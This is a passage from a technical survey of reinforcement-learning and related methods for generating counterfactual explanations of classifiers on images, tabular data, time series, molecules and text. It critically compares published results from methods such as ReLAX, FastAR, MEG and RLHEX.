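### Images, and what the autoencoder adds to the edit

Samoilescu and colleagues ran nearly the same training procedure on two image datasets, without the consistency loss. For MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, the autoencoder compresses 784 pixels into 32 numbers. For CelebA, which contains celebrity photographs, it compresses 128-by-128-pixel images into 128 numbers. The classifier being explained sorts the CelebA faces into four classes, by whether the person looks young or old and is smiling or not. As evidence that the edits work, the paper presents sample images with the classifier's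 output underneath. It gives no validity figure for either dataset, so the results show that the method can work on images but not how often it does.

So much compression loses detail, and the loss becomes part of the edit. Write x for the original image, z for its code, z′ for the actor's new code and dec for the decoder. The difference between the edited image and the original is

dec(z′) − x = [dec(z′) − dec(z)] + [dec(z) − x]

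The first bracket is the change the actor made. The second is the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which is present even if the actor doesn't change the code. A viewer who compares the edited face with the photograph sees both combined, and may mistake a smoothed background or a lost earring for something the classifier responded to.

For CelebA, Samoilescu and colleagues show each edited face next to the reconstruction of the original photograph. This leaves out the autoencoder's reconstruction error, so the visible difference is the actor's change. But the explanation was supposed to be about the photograph, and the comparison starts from its reconstruction. They acknowledge that the quality of the autoencoder limits the method and that better reconstructions would give better counterfactuals.

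Reconstruction error also affects time series. Part of the distance Li and colleagues report would remain even if the actor changed nothing, and they attribute some of the irregularities left in the GunPoint curves to the autoencoder. A useful check in either setting is to send the unedited reconstruction to the model being explained. If the output has already flipped, whatever the autoencoder lost caused the flip, and the actor's change doesn't explain it. If the output hasn't flipped, the actor's change was needed, though the lost detail may have made the flip easier.

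## How does a policy edit one feature at a time?

A *stepwise policy* changes features directly instead of going through a latent code. It changes one feature, then the model being explained evaluates the result. If the output has flipped, the episode ends. Otherwise the policy makes another change. Features it never selects normally keep their original values, so the edit doesn't spread across the whole input. Each change is also to a feature people already know by name, such as income or age. But the policy has to learn a sequence of choices, and the main reward comes only at the end.

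### Choosing a feature, then an amount

At each step, ReLAX, Chen and colleagues' method, chooses which feature to change and by how much. The state holds the current feature values and a record of which features the agent has already changed. The agent can change each feature only once, so with ten editable features an episode lasts at most ten steps. Researchers can also restrict the amounts, for example by allowing education only to rise.

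In the small model from earlier, the score was 2a + b − 3 and the output flipped at 0. A ReLAX agent would have to get the amount right the first time it changed a feature, because it couldn't raise a by 0.25 twice, or raise b and then undo it.

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms can choose from a list or output a continuous number, but not both. Chen and colleagues use P-DQN, which does both with two networks. The first outputs an amount to change each feature by. The second estimates the return from making each change alone, and the agent makes the change with the highest estimate. In the small model, with a = 0.5, b = 1.0 and λ = 0.1, a well-trained first network would output an increase of 0.5 for a and 1.0 for b. The second would estimate returns of 0.95 and 0.90, so the agent would raise a.

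The second network learns from the rewards and from its own estimates for later states. The first network then adjusts its proposals to increase those estimates, much as CFRL's actor learns from its critic. During training, the agent sometimes picks a feature at random so that it doesn't settle too early on the same few features.

The curiosity bonus uses two more networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to predict the first one's output for each state the agent visits. The prediction error is larger for unfamiliar states, so it measures novelty. Another pair of networks does the same for actions. The bonus shrinks as the agent explores, so later in training the reward depends mainly on the flip and the distance.

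Chen and colleagues tested ReLAX-Global, which trains a single policy for all inputs, and ReLAX-Local, which starts from that policy and trains it further on random points around one input. On the sonar dataset, with edits limited to five of the 60 features, the extra training raised validity from 76% to 90% and the average number of features changed from 2.95 to 3.19. A local policy trained from scratch reached only 80% validity and took more than twice as long as one that started from the global policy. ReLAX-Local is less useful for interpreting the policy, though, because what it learns in the extra training applies only to one input and the points around it.

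### ReLAX compared with other methods

The experiments used five fairly small tabular datasets of 208 to 5,000 records each. One of the main competing methods was LORE, which creates artificial inputs near the original input, fits a small decision tree to the explained model's outputs for them, and reads counterfactual rules from the tree.

When Chen and colleagues allowed only a few features to change, both versions of ReLAX had higher validity than the other methods. They acknowledge that LORE can match or exceed ReLAX's validity when the limit is looser. But they also claim that ReLAX "outperforms all the competitors in every single metric", which their own results for proximity contradict. Lower numbers mean closer edits:

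| Dataset and explained model | ReLAX-Global | ReLAX-Local | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, random forest | 4.46 | 4.49 | 4.63 |
| Breast cancer, neural network | 5.92 | 5.87 | 5.63 |
| Diabetes, AdaBoost | 4.41 | 4.50 | 4.76 |
| Sonar, neural network | 7.32 | 7.66 | 7.36 |
| Wave, XGBoost | 5.93 | 6.02 | 6.60 |
| Wave, neural network | 6.38 | 6.50 | 6.41 |

LORE produced the closest edits for the breast cancer neural network, and it beat ReLAX-Local on all three neural networks. ReLAX did better on the three tree ensembles. Many of the gaps are small, and the results don't show how much the distances varied across the five repeats of each experiment, so the order of the methods could easily change in some rows.

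Chen and colleagues also claim that ReLAX performs consistently regardless of the size of the network it explains, because it uses only the network's outputs. They tested this on the sonar data by increasing both hidden layers from 64 units to 256. LORE's validity fell from 90% to 60%, ReLAX-Global's from 90% to 76%, and ReLAX-Local's from 95% to 90%. Both versions of ReLAX declined less than LORE, but the global version still got noticeably worse. A larger network can have a more complicated boundary between its classes, which makes the search harder even for a method that uses only outputs.

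### Small steps and causal rules

FastAR, the stepwise method of Verma and colleagues, can take up to 50 actions and change the same feature many times. In their worked examples, each action moves one feature up or down by one unit. Verma and colleagues call the action space in their experiments continuous, but Sun, Aoki and Wilson (2024), who compared FastAR with their own method in *No Dtrain*, describe FastAR's actions as discrete and fixed.

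Verma and colleagues train the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy assigns a probability to each possible action. After a batch of episodes, PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers it for those that turned out worse. PPO also limits how far a single update can move the policy, which makes training more stable.

The agent gets rewards for flipping the output and for getting closer to a flip. Each step also has two penalties, one for the change itself and one for implausibility, based on the distance between the new state and the nearest record in the training data. An agent that makes a change and later undoes it is penalized for both moves, and for any unusual states it passes through, even if the final input looks ordinary. This makes sense for an applicant who would have to live through every intermediate state, but it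 matters less to an auditor who only wants to know what the model outputs for the final input.

The transition rule can also contain a *structural causal model*, a set of formulas for how some features depend on others. When the agent changes a feature, the program recalculates every feature that depends on it. If nobody knows the formulas, designers can supply rougher rules. For the Adult and Credit Default datasets, Verma and colleagues specified that age and education cannot fall and that raising education raises age. FastAR's edits always followed these rules.

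They compared FastAR with several other methods, including a greedy search and the random-search version of DiCE:

| Dataset | Method | Validity | Features changed | Numerical distance | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | FastAR | 97.3% | 1.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| German Credit | Greedy | 49.8% | 1.81 | 0.07 | 4.59 |
| German Credit | DiCE, random | 100% | 1.93 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
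| Adult | FastAR | 100% | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.015 |
| Adult | Greedy | 97.7% | 1.18 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Adult | DiCE, random | 100% | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Credit Default | FastAR | 99.9% | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Credit Default | Greedy | 65.1% | 1.25 | 0.15 | 4.67 |
| Credit Default | DiCE, random | 100% | 2.33 | 5.80 | 0.39 |

Most of FastAR's edit sequences change only one feature, and on Adult the average is 1.00. Any plan that raised education would also have raised age, changing at least two features, so the policy can hardly have raised education at all. The same is true of Credit Default, where at most about 1% of the edits could have changed a second feature. FastAR's perfect score on the causal rules shows that it didn't break them, but it almost never used the rule linking education to age.

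### Telling the policy which class it starts from

Saleem and colleagues tested whether a policy like FastAR's would learn better if its state included the explained model's predicted class. They trained two versions, identical except for this input, ten times each on seven datasets with between 569 and 581,012 records. The explained model was XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees. Both versions used PPO and received a reward only at the end of an episode. A policy earned 10 points for flipping the predicted class, with adjustments of up to about 1 point each for the number of features changed and the distance. It lost 1 point if it ran out of steps.

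Adding the class raised validity on every dataset:

| Dataset | Validity without the class | Validity with the class |
|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 95% | 99% |
| German Credit | 91% | 97% |
| Adult | 88% | 95% |
| Default Credit | 91% | 99% |
| Penicillin | 94% | 99% |
| Heart Disease | 92% | 97% |
| Forest Cover | 99% | 100% |

The edits also became sparser on five datasets and closer to the original on four. On Adult, they became slightly less sparse and moved farther away. Saleem and colleagues suggest that this could happen because the flip is worth much more than the other parts of the reward. Training usually converged sooner with the class included, but on Adult it took longer and reached a much better result.

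Saleem and colleagues suspect that nobody had tried this before because machine-learning researchers learn to avoid *data leakage*, which happens when a model receives the answer it is supposed to predict. Leakage isn't a problem here because the policy's job is to change the explained model's prediction, and anyone with query access can obtain the current prediction.

The set-up suggests that the predicted class helps mainly by showing the policy which way to change the prediction. Episodes start from records in both classes, and the goal is always to reach the other class. The predicted class stays the same until it flips, which ends the episode. Without it, the policy would have to learn a rough copy of the explained model to work out from the features whether to turn a refusal into an acceptance or the reverse.

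If this is right, giving the policy the input's class should add no information when every input starts in the same class, as in Verma and colleagues' experiments, where the policy only had to turn unfavourable decisions into favourable ones. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) notes that a FastAR policy can serve only one desired output, and it uses a separate policy for each class in its experiments. Training two policies supplies the same information as giving one policy the class.

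### What does the policy gain over simple search?

Saleem and colleagues also tested ReLAX and the random version of DiCE. ReLAX had 100% validity on all seven datasets, and so did DiCE on the six where they ran it. Their own policy reached 95% on Adult and 97% on two other datasets, although they describe it as consistently reaching about 99%. For someone who only needs an edit that flips the output, random search is at least as reliable as their policy, and it needs no training.

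The evidence for the learned policies is stronger on the size of the edits. Saleem and colleagues' policy beat DiCE in both sparsity and proximity on five of the six datasets. On the sixth, Heart Disease, its counterfactuals were more than twice as far from the original as DiCE's. In Verma and colleagues' results, DiCE moved numerical features about three times as far as FastAR on German Credit, 20 times as far on Adult, and hundreds of times as far on Credit Default.

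Some of this gap may be easy to close. Once a random search has found an edit that works, it can move a changed number halfway back to its original value. If the output stays flipped, it moves the number farther back, and if not, it moves the number toward the edited value again. Ten such queries narrow the position of a single boundary to about a thousandth of the original change. With this extra stage, random search would be a stronger baseline for a learned policy and still fairly simple.

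On Adult, greedy search flipped 97.7% of outputs with the same average numerical distance as FastAR, so there was little left for a learned policy to improve. On the two credit datasets, greedy search flipped only about half of the outputs on one and two-thirds on the other, whereas FastAR flipped nearly all of them. Greedy search probably gets stuck when no single action looks worthwhile, as in Shavit and Moses's example of the two peaks, and learning to plan ahead seems to help in those cases.

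FastAR is also faster after training. On Adult it saves about 0.2 seconds per edit compared with DiCE, or roughly 25 minutes over the 7,229 people in the test. On German Credit it saves about 26 seconds in total. FastAR saves time overall only if these savings exceed its training time.

FastAR follows the causal rules because they are built into its environment, not because its network learned them. A simple search that used the same environment would follow them too. DiCE broke some of the rules in 2% to 10% of cases, but it didn't have access to all of them.

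### Training a policy for a single time series

CFRL and FastAR need a collection of records to train on, but a patient or a loan applicant may have only their own record and a way to query the model. Sun and colleagues designed NTD-CFE for this situation. It trains a policy from scratch for each input, and it handles ordinary tables as well as multivariate time series, in which several features change over time.

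Each action specifies a time step, a feature and an amount. For a numerical feature, the program adds the amount at the chosen time step and at every later one. In a series of yearly figures for a country, one action might raise health spending from 2010 onwards. Longer series give the policy more time steps to choose from, but it never has to produce hundreds of separate changes. The resulting edits are also simple enough to describe in a sentence.

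The reward is 0 until the output flips, and then 1 minus a penalty for distance from the original. Sun and colleagues leave out the penalty before the flip because, when flips are rare, the agent could otherwise learn to stay close to the original and never produce a valid edit. After each episode, training makes rewarded actions more likely. The program stores every valid edit it finds and returns the closest one.

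The policy therefore only guides the search and has no use afterwards. As with ReLAX-Local, one cannot learn anything general from it about how the explained model treats different people, so only the edit is left to interpret.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on models with known rules, using health and economic data for Albania. One model gave the desired output only if both GDP per person and health spending were above average in the last five years, and the edit raised both. A second model required only one of the two, and the edit raised GDP. Both edits match the rules, but a reader who saw only the second wouldn't learn that raising health spending would also have worked.

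Users can find such alternatives by changing the penalty for editing each feature. When Sun and colleagues multiplied the penalty for changing GDP by ten, or divided the penalty for changing health spending by ten, the search raised health spending instead. It left irrelevant features, such as forest area and carbon dioxide emissions, unchanged even when the penalty for editing them was low. The test covers only one country and two simple rules, but it is more informative than checking whether the prediction flips, because the right answer is known.

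The main experiments tested each method on 45 combinations, made up of nine datasets with five models to explain for each. CFRL failed completely in 30 combinations, and FastAR failed completely in 34 of the 40 it could run without running out of memory. Sun and colleagues point out that neither method was designed for multivariate time series. CoMTE is a more suitable comparison. It replaces parts of the original series with parts of a real series for which the model already gives the desired output.

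NTD-CFE always made smaller and sparser edits than the methods it could fairly be compared with. On eRing, one of the nine datasets, with a recurrent neural network as the explained model, it changed 31 values per series on average, while CoMTE changed 260. But CoMTE was more reliable, with a higher success rate in 15 of the 45 combinations and a lower one in three. Where both methods always succeeded, CoMTE's edits were more plausible in 19 of 27 combinations and equally plausible in the other eight. This is expected, because CoMTE copies from real data that NTD-CFE never receives.

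In its worst case, NTD-CFE succeeded on only 0.68% of inputs. A longer search raised this to 76.87% but required more queries. The method depends on finding the desired output often enough to learn from it, so it should work poorly on a model that rarely gives that output. The experiments also assumed that every numerical feature had an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone with a single record couldn't calculate this scaling and would need another source for each feature's typical range.

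It isn't clear that people would prefer the sparser edits. *GenFacts* (Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues, 2025) tested a generative method on radar recordings of gestures and on the paths of handwritten letters. Its edits were more plausible than competing methods' and received the highest interpretability scores in a user study. Seifi and colleagues conclude that sparsity alone isn't enough. They were evaluating their own method, but the result is a reason not to assume that NTD-CFE's 31 changes are easier to understand than CoMTE's 260.

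### Does the order of the steps mean anything?

The order of the steps can affect what a reader believes, even though it isn't part of the explained model's input. The invented lender's applicant has 70 points and needs 80. Raising her income by £4,000 and her savings by £2,000 brings her to exactly 80. If the policy raises income first, she reaches 78 points and the lender still refuses her, so the savings appear to make the difference. If it raises savings first, she reaches 72, and the income appears to make the difference. The lender's rule and the final edit are the same in both cases, so coming last doesn't show that a step is the most important.

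Each intermediate step is a real query, so the sequence shows that certain smaller edits weren't enough. But it covers only some of the possible combinations. In an example from Saleem and colleagues, the policy raises feature 1, then raises feature 3, then lowers feature 2, and the output flips. The first change wasn't enough alone, and the first two weren't enough together, but lowering feature 2 might have been sufficient by itself. Four more queries would cover the remaining combinations and show whether all three changes were needed.

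Steps can also depend on how a dataset numbers its categories. In most of Saleem and colleagues' datasets, each category has a number, and an action moves that number up or down by one. Suppose a dataset numbers occupations alphabetically, with clerk as 0, driver as 1 and engineer as 2. To change clerk to engineer, the policy has to pass through driver. If the output flips there, the episode ends and the explanation gives driver as the new occupation. Under a different numbering, it might have given engineer.

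A sequence may well be easier to follow for someone who intends to carry out the edit. Verma and colleagues cite a study by Singh and colleagues (2021) in which 54 participants each considered 15 scenarios and chose between advice given all at once and advice given in steps. Overall, they preferred the steps, but this doesn't show that steps help people understand the model better. The benefit also depends on the steps being meaningful. With the smallest step size in Saleem and colleagues' experiments, moving a number by a third of its range takes about 33 actions, which a reader would rather see as one change.

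Order means more when it comes from records of what people actually do. Madaan and Bedathur (2026), in *Follow the Herd*, train a generative model, without reinforcement learning, to predict a person's next state from their current one. They treat common transitions as cheap and rare ones as costly:

cost of moving from x to x′ ∝ −log p(x′ | x)

Here p(x′ | x) is the probability that someone in state x moves next to state x′. If people in the data usually finish a degree before becoming engineers, a plan that follows the likely transitions will put the degree first. The order then describes how people's circumstances tend to change, although the loan model still uses only the final state. In Madaan and Bedathur's experiments, though, the generative model could learn only the sequences they had built into the data. Two of the three datasets were synthetic, and the third added invented changes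 over time to the Adult records.

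## How are molecules edited to change a predicted property?

Chemists draw a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines between them. Many models that predict toxicity or solubility are *graph neural networks*, which take this graph as input. No atom is halfway between carbon and nitrogen, so a gradient is little use for editing a molecule. A stepwise policy can instead add an atom, or add, strengthen, weaken or remove a bond, at each step.

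Chemistry also limits which moves are valid. Each element has a *valence*, the number of bonds its atoms normally form, such as four for carbon, two for oxygen and one for fluorine. A double bond counts as two, and hydrogen atoms fill any remaining bonds. Before each step, a program can list every move, discard those that give an atom too many bonds, and let the policy choose from the rest. *Optimization of Molecules via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Kearnes and colleagues, 2018) describes MolDQN, which uses such an action set to design molecules with better properties. Methods without this check can produce invalid molecules. *GCFX* (2026) shows edits from GCFExplainer, a random-walk method, that contain a fluorine atom with four bonds and a carbon atom with six.

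The validity check on MolDQN's edits covers only the molecule's two-dimensional structure. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Molecular Design* (2023) points out that a molecule edited this way may have no possible three-dimensional shape.

### MEG's reward

MEG (Molecular Explanation Generator) uses MolDQN's moves to explain a model instead of designing a drug. In Numeroso and Bacciu (2021), in *MEG*, the state is the current molecule and a deep Q-network estimates the return of each legal move. For a classifier, the reward is

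−α · p(c | m′) + (1 − α) · K(m, m′)

Here m is the original molecule, m′ is the edited one, c is the class the explained model predicted for m, and p is the model's probability for c. K measures similarity, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The agent receives reward for every drop in the probability, so it doesn't have to find a change in the predicted class by chance.

For a model that predicts a number instead of a class, the first term becomes α · β · |s(m′) − s(m)|, where s is the predicted value. The sign β is +1 if the edit moves the prediction farther from the original molecule's measured value, and −1 if it moves the prediction closer. Training therefore requires the measured value as well as the model's output.

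K has two parts. The first, Tanimoto similarity, is the number of small fragments the two molecules share divided by the number found in either. If each molecule has ten fragments and they share eight, their similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. The second compares the vectors that the explained model computes internally for the two molecules. This requires access to the model's internals, although Numeroso and Bacciu describe MEG as using only inputs and outputs. Someone without that access could run MEG with Tanimoto similarity alone.

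### One edit, bond by bond

Pentachlorophenol is a pesticide that barely dissolves in water. It has a ring of six carbon atoms, five of which each carry a chlorine atom, while the sixth carries an oxygen atom with a hydrogen attached. The model being explained predicts a solubility of −4.01 on a logarithmic scale, and the measured value is −4.28.

In one of MEG's edits, the policy removes the bond between the ring and the oxygen. The oxygen and its hydrogen drop out of the molecule, and a new hydrogen bonds to the ring carbon in their place. The result is pentachlorobenzene, which is predicted to be about 80 times less soluble than the original molecule (the predicted value falls to −5.93). With α = 0.5, the reward would be 0.5 × 1.92 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 1.28, fairly close to the 1.23 that Numeroso and Bacciu report.

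The same three edits had already appeared in a workshop paper, Numeroso and Bacciu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Graph Networks with Molecular Counterfactuals*, which scored them by Tanimoto similarity alone:

| Edit to pentachlorophenol | Predicted solubility (log) | Tanimoto similarity | Combined similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.01 | – | – |
| Oxygen altered (first way) | −6.11 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
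| Oxygen removed | −5.93 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Oxygen altered (second way) | −5.07 | 0.28 | 0.63 |

The similarity doubles because the new score combines structural similarity with the similarity between the model's internal vectors for the original and edited molecules. If both parts have equal weight, the vectors must be about 97% similar. Much of the 0.64 therefore comes from the vectors rather than from shared structure.

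### Is a policy needed for one edit?

Numeroso and Bacciu limited each episode to a single step to keep the edited molecules similar to the originals, so MEG's experiments did not involve the planning that helped stepwise policies on credit data. The researchers trained for 3,000 epochs and kept the ten best edits for each molecule. But pentachlorophenol has only 12 atoms besides hydrogen, joined by 12 bonds, and only the oxygen has a hydrogen that another atom could replace. Valence rules therefore allow at most a few dozen single edits, and a program could try them all.

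*Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification* (Teufel, Leinweber and Friederich, 2025) follows MEG's general procedure but, instead of training an agent, lists every allowed edit and keeps the ten that change the prediction most. For single edits, this always finds the best one, which a trained policy can miss. The number of combinations grows quickly with each additional edit, so a policy might still be worth training for longer sequences, but the MEG experiments didn't test this.

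Numeroso and Bacciu print ten edits to five molecules, but these were chosen from among the best, so they don't show how often MEG succeeds. No chemist assessed them. The edits did reveal some worrying behaviour in the model. It classified one toxic molecule as toxic with 99% confidence, then as non-toxic with 93% confidence after MEG added a single carbon atom.

### Editing a drug and its target together

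A drug works by binding to a target protein, and some models take both the drug and the protein as inputs to predict how tightly they will bind. *Counterfactual Explanation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Drug Target Prediction* (Nguyen, Quinn and colleagues, 2021) introduces MACDA, a method for finding which part of the drug interacts with which part of the protein in the model's prediction. MACDA trains two agents together. One edits the drug with MolDQN's moves. The other replaces one of the protein's amino acids with alanine, a small amino acid that biologists use in the same way in laboratory experiments. Each agent has its own policy and a critic that also uses the other agent's action. Episodes again last one step.

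The main part of the reward is a joint effect:

joint effect = (change from both edits) − (change from the drug edit alone) − (change from the protein edit alone)

Each change is an absolute difference in predicted binding strength. The reward counts the first change as negative if binding gets stronger, and adds small terms for similarity. Nguyen and colleagues reason that if two parts interact, editing both should matter more than the sum of editing each. Three invented models show that this isn't always so:

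| How the invented model works | Drug edit alone | Protein edit alone | Both edits | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each part adds 1 to binding | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Binding gains 1 only if both parts are present | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Binding gains 1 if either part is present | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

A hydrogen bond between drug and protein is most like the second model, because removing either end breaks the bond and removing the other end then changes nothing. The reward penalises this pattern and favours the third model, in which each part can substitute for the other.

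Nguyen and colleagues tested MACDA on the protein ABL1 with 50 drugs. MACDA's average joint effect was 0.0254, compared with 0.0178 for a two-agent version of MEG and −0.0085 for pairing the best separate edits. MACDA's edited drugs were slightly less similar to the originals than those from the MEG version (0.921 against 0.927). Binding strength is on a logarithmic scale, so a joint effect of 0.0254 corresponds to a change of only about 6% in the predicted binding constant.

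For the drug nilotinib, two of the three highest-scoring edits changed the same ring-shaped group together with the amino acid at position 286, and the MACDA paper reports a hydrogen bond between the two in the crystal structure. Across all the drugs, most of the amino acids that MACDA replaced most often were at or near known binding sites. This is encouraging, but the paper doesn't report how many would be near a binding site by chance. The reward should also tend to miss interactions like hydrogen bonds, so the nilotinib match is weaker support for the joint effect than it first appears.

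### Ten molecules to explain a whole dataset

MEG and MACDA explain one prediction at a time. *Global Human-guided Counterfactual Explanations for Molecular Properties via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) presents RLHEX, a method that returns ten molecules as explanations, a set meant to be small enough for an expert to check by hand. All ten get the desired output. Each molecule *covers* an input molecule if the two are close enough, and the explanations are "global" in that the ten together should cover as many inputs as possible.

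"Human-guided" suggests that chemists rated the explanations during training, but none did. Wang and colleagues took three principles from earlier research: an explanation should flip the output, be a valid molecule, and belong to a small set that covers many inputs. They wrote these into the reward for a candidate C:

score(C) = valid(C) · [p(C) + 10 · cov(C)]

Here valid(C) is 1 if chemistry software finds no errors in the molecule and 0 otherwise, p(C) is the probability the explained model gives the desired class, and cov(C) is the share of inputs that C covers. One explanation they show covers 23% of its dataset, which adds 2.3 to its score, while flipping the output can add at most 1. After the search, they discard any candidate that doesn't flip the output.

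RLHEX works on latent codes, like the one-pass methods. A generator pretrained on other molecules encodes the input molecule, the policy shifts the code, and the generator builds a new molecule from it. The new molecule becomes the next input, for up to 20 rounds. The generator assembles molecules from large fragments common in real molecules. Wang and colleagues chose this generator because chemists think in terms of such fragments rather than single atoms.

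They compared RLHEX with GCFExplainer and with simulated annealing, a partly random search that uses the same generator and the same reward but trains no policy:

| Dataset | Coverage, RLHEX | Coverage, annealing | Coverage, GCFExplainer | Average distance, RLHEX | Average distance, annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS (activity against HIV) | 82.2% | 76.1% | 64.7% | 0.837 | 0.847 |
| Mutagenicity | 90.9% | 89.4% | 80.6% | 0.813 | 0.816 |
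| Dipole (polarity) | 89.6% | 87.2% | 76.2% | 0.833 | 0.832 |

The policy clearly helps on the AIDS dataset. On Mutagenicity, its 1.5-point advantage is smaller than the variation between runs. Much of the coverage comes from the generator, since coverage on Mutagenicity fell only from 91.4% to 88.7% with random, untrained shifts to the code.

The distance between an input and its explanation is a bigger problem for interpretation. Wang and colleagues count an input as covered if an explanation lies within a distance of 0.87. If distance is 1 minus Tanimoto similarity, as is usual, the two molecules may have only 13% of their fragments in common. The pentachlorophenol edits scored about 30% on that measure. An explanation this far from its input differs in many places, so a reader can't tell which difference flipped the output.

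Molecular chemists then commented on two of the explanations, without laboratory tests. For AIDS, they noted that the covered molecules also had joined rings and hydroxyl groups, but the three joined rings in the explanation resembled known HIV drugs. For Dipole, they said that both the explanation and the covered molecules had polar bonds, but the explanation's bent shape let the bonds' effects add up. Wang and colleagues report that the comments generally agreed with the explanations. They don't give the number of chemists or any ratings, and the chemists had no random molecules to judge for comparison.

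In their comments, the chemists explained why the molecule is probably polar, which may or may not be why the model predicted that it was. The model's input was a list of atoms and bonds, with no information about three-dimensional shape.

### What came after

Newer work on molecular counterfactuals has mostly stopped using reinforcement learning. In *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026) say that MEG, a reinforcement-learning method, needs extensive domain knowledge to specify its possible states and is hard to apply elsewhere, and they leave it out of their comparison. *Model agnostic generation of counterfactual explanations for molecules* had already introduced MMACE, which randomly changes a text representation of the molecule and needs no trained policy. *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual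 Masking* (2025) presents a method that replaces one part of a molecule with fragments from a generative model, and reports that MMACE's edits stayed closer to the original molecules than this method's did.

*Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (Bechtoldt and Bender, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic molecules. The diffusion model can change atoms and bond types across the whole molecule, and in some examples it swaps one functional group for another. Bechtoldt and Bender also check each flipped prediction on a second, separately trained model. Reinforcement learning is still common in molecular design. *MolAct* (2025), for example, uses it to train an agent that adds, removes or substitutes functional groups, but to improve molecules rather than explain a model.

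### What does a named functional group tell a chemist?

A *functional group* is a small arrangement of atoms that tends to behave similarly in different molecules. The oxygen and hydrogen in pentachlorophenol form a hydroxyl group, which can attract water molecules. When MEG removes this group and the predicted solubility falls, a chemist will probably conclude that the model has learned how hydroxyl groups affect solubility.

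The edit fits that account, but it would also fit a model that only counted oxygen atoms. MEG's other two edits presumably kept the oxygen, because valence allows only two kinds of single edit at this oxygen, removing it or attaching another atom to it. Predicted solubility still fell, which wouldn't happen if the model only counted oxygen atoms. But the drop could come from a model that added points for oxygen and subtracted more for every other heavy atom, without detecting hydroxyl groups.

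Describing an edit only by the element involved can be misleading too. MEG removed a sulphur atom from the pesticide phosalone, and predicted solubility fell from −5.31 to −6.95. It added a sulphur atom to another pesticide, thiofanox, and predicted solubility fell again, from −1.75 to −2.94. Numeroso and Bacciu take these results as a sign that the model may be untrustworthy. But sulphur's effect can depend on the atoms around it, so "sulphur" may be too coarse a description of what changed.

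Larger actions make edits easier to read but can hide which atoms affect the prediction. Suppose a policy can remove only one atom at a time, and the model's prediction flips only after the policy has removed all three heavy atoms of a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygens). The policy could have stopped earlier but didn't, which is some evidence that the model responds to more than one of those atoms. If "remove the nitro group" is a single action, the explanation will include the whole group even when removing one oxygen would have been enough. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) edits molecules with a fixed list of chemists' substitutions, such as turning an amide into an ester or a chlorine atom into a bromine atom. Every edit from such a list has a chemical name, regardless of what the model has learned.

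When an edit changes the prediction, a chemist can conclude that the prediction for that molecule depends on something the edit removed or added. To find out whether the whole edited group matters, she could change only part of it, or make the same edit in other molecules where the group has different neighbours. *MPGE* (2026) makes a similar point about explanations that keep a prediction the same, since more than one structure can do so and the prediction alone doesn't determine which to choose.

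She may also care more about the real molecule than about the model. Teufel and colleagues tested this with a solubility-related property that software can calculate exactly for any molecule, so they could check whether each edit changed the true value as well as the prediction. About 95% of edits passed with their best models, and 77% passed with a slightly less accurate one. Discarding edits on which the model was uncertain raised these figures by four to nine percentage points. This is an easy case, because the models had learned the property almost perfectly. MEG's toxicity model was wrong on 23% of its test molecules, and no software can calculate the true toxicity of an edited molecule.

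## What edits does the search find in text?

Edits to text are easier to read than edits to molecules, but they may not be easier to interpret. The policy that makes them is rewarded based on the explained model's output, and that model may not use words the way a reader does.

### Deleting words until the output flips

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) trained a policy to change a classifier's output by deleting as few words as possible from a hotel review. The average review had 120 words, which gives about 10³⁶ possible sets of deletions, too many to try them all.

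The policy goes through the review and decides whether to keep or delete each word. Only at the end does the classifier evaluate the remaining text. If its output has flipped, the reward is 1 divided by the number of deleted words, and otherwise it is 0. Each switch between keeping and deleting within a sentence adds a penalty. Deleting a four-word phrase from the middle of a sentence takes two switches, while deleting four scattered words can take eight, so the policy learns to remove whole phrases.

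Dividing the reward by the number of words deleted favours risky edits. A two-word deletion that flips the output half the time gets an average reward of 0.25, while a five-word deletion that always flips it gets 0.2. The best policy under this reward may therefore fail to flip the output for some reviews where a slightly longer deletion would have worked.

The reviewers had scored hotels from 1 to 5 on value, rooms, service and location, and the classifiers predicted these scores. One classifier was an LSTM, which reads text in sequence, and the other was a memory network, which gives some words and sentences more weight than others. In the sample reviews that Li and colleagues print, the policy picked out phrases about the aspect being scored. It had to delete more words to flip the LSTM's output than the memory network's, and it sometimes removed passages about other aspects. Li and colleagues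 take this as a sign that the memory network is the better model.

The samples show that a policy can find sensible phrases, but the paper reports no flip rate and no test of the deletions on readers. The LSTM was also a weak classifier, predicting the right score for only 30% of reviews on rooms, where random guessing would get about 20%. The policy took the classifier's internal representation of each word as input, so this search needed access to more than the classifier's outputs.

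Some deletions are easy to interpret. In a separate experiment without reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues deleted single words from film reviews. One favourable review reads "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", and a classifier predicted its rating better without "skip". The classifier had probably treated "skip" as a criticism.

### Meaningless words that keep the output

Deletions often leave broken sentences, which are rare in the whole reviews used to train the classifier. If the output changes, the cause might be the missing phrase or the broken grammar.

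Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* that models can behave strangely on such text. They used gradients rather than reinforcement learning to remove the least important word at each step for as long as the output stayed the same. One would expect the remaining words to be the important ones.

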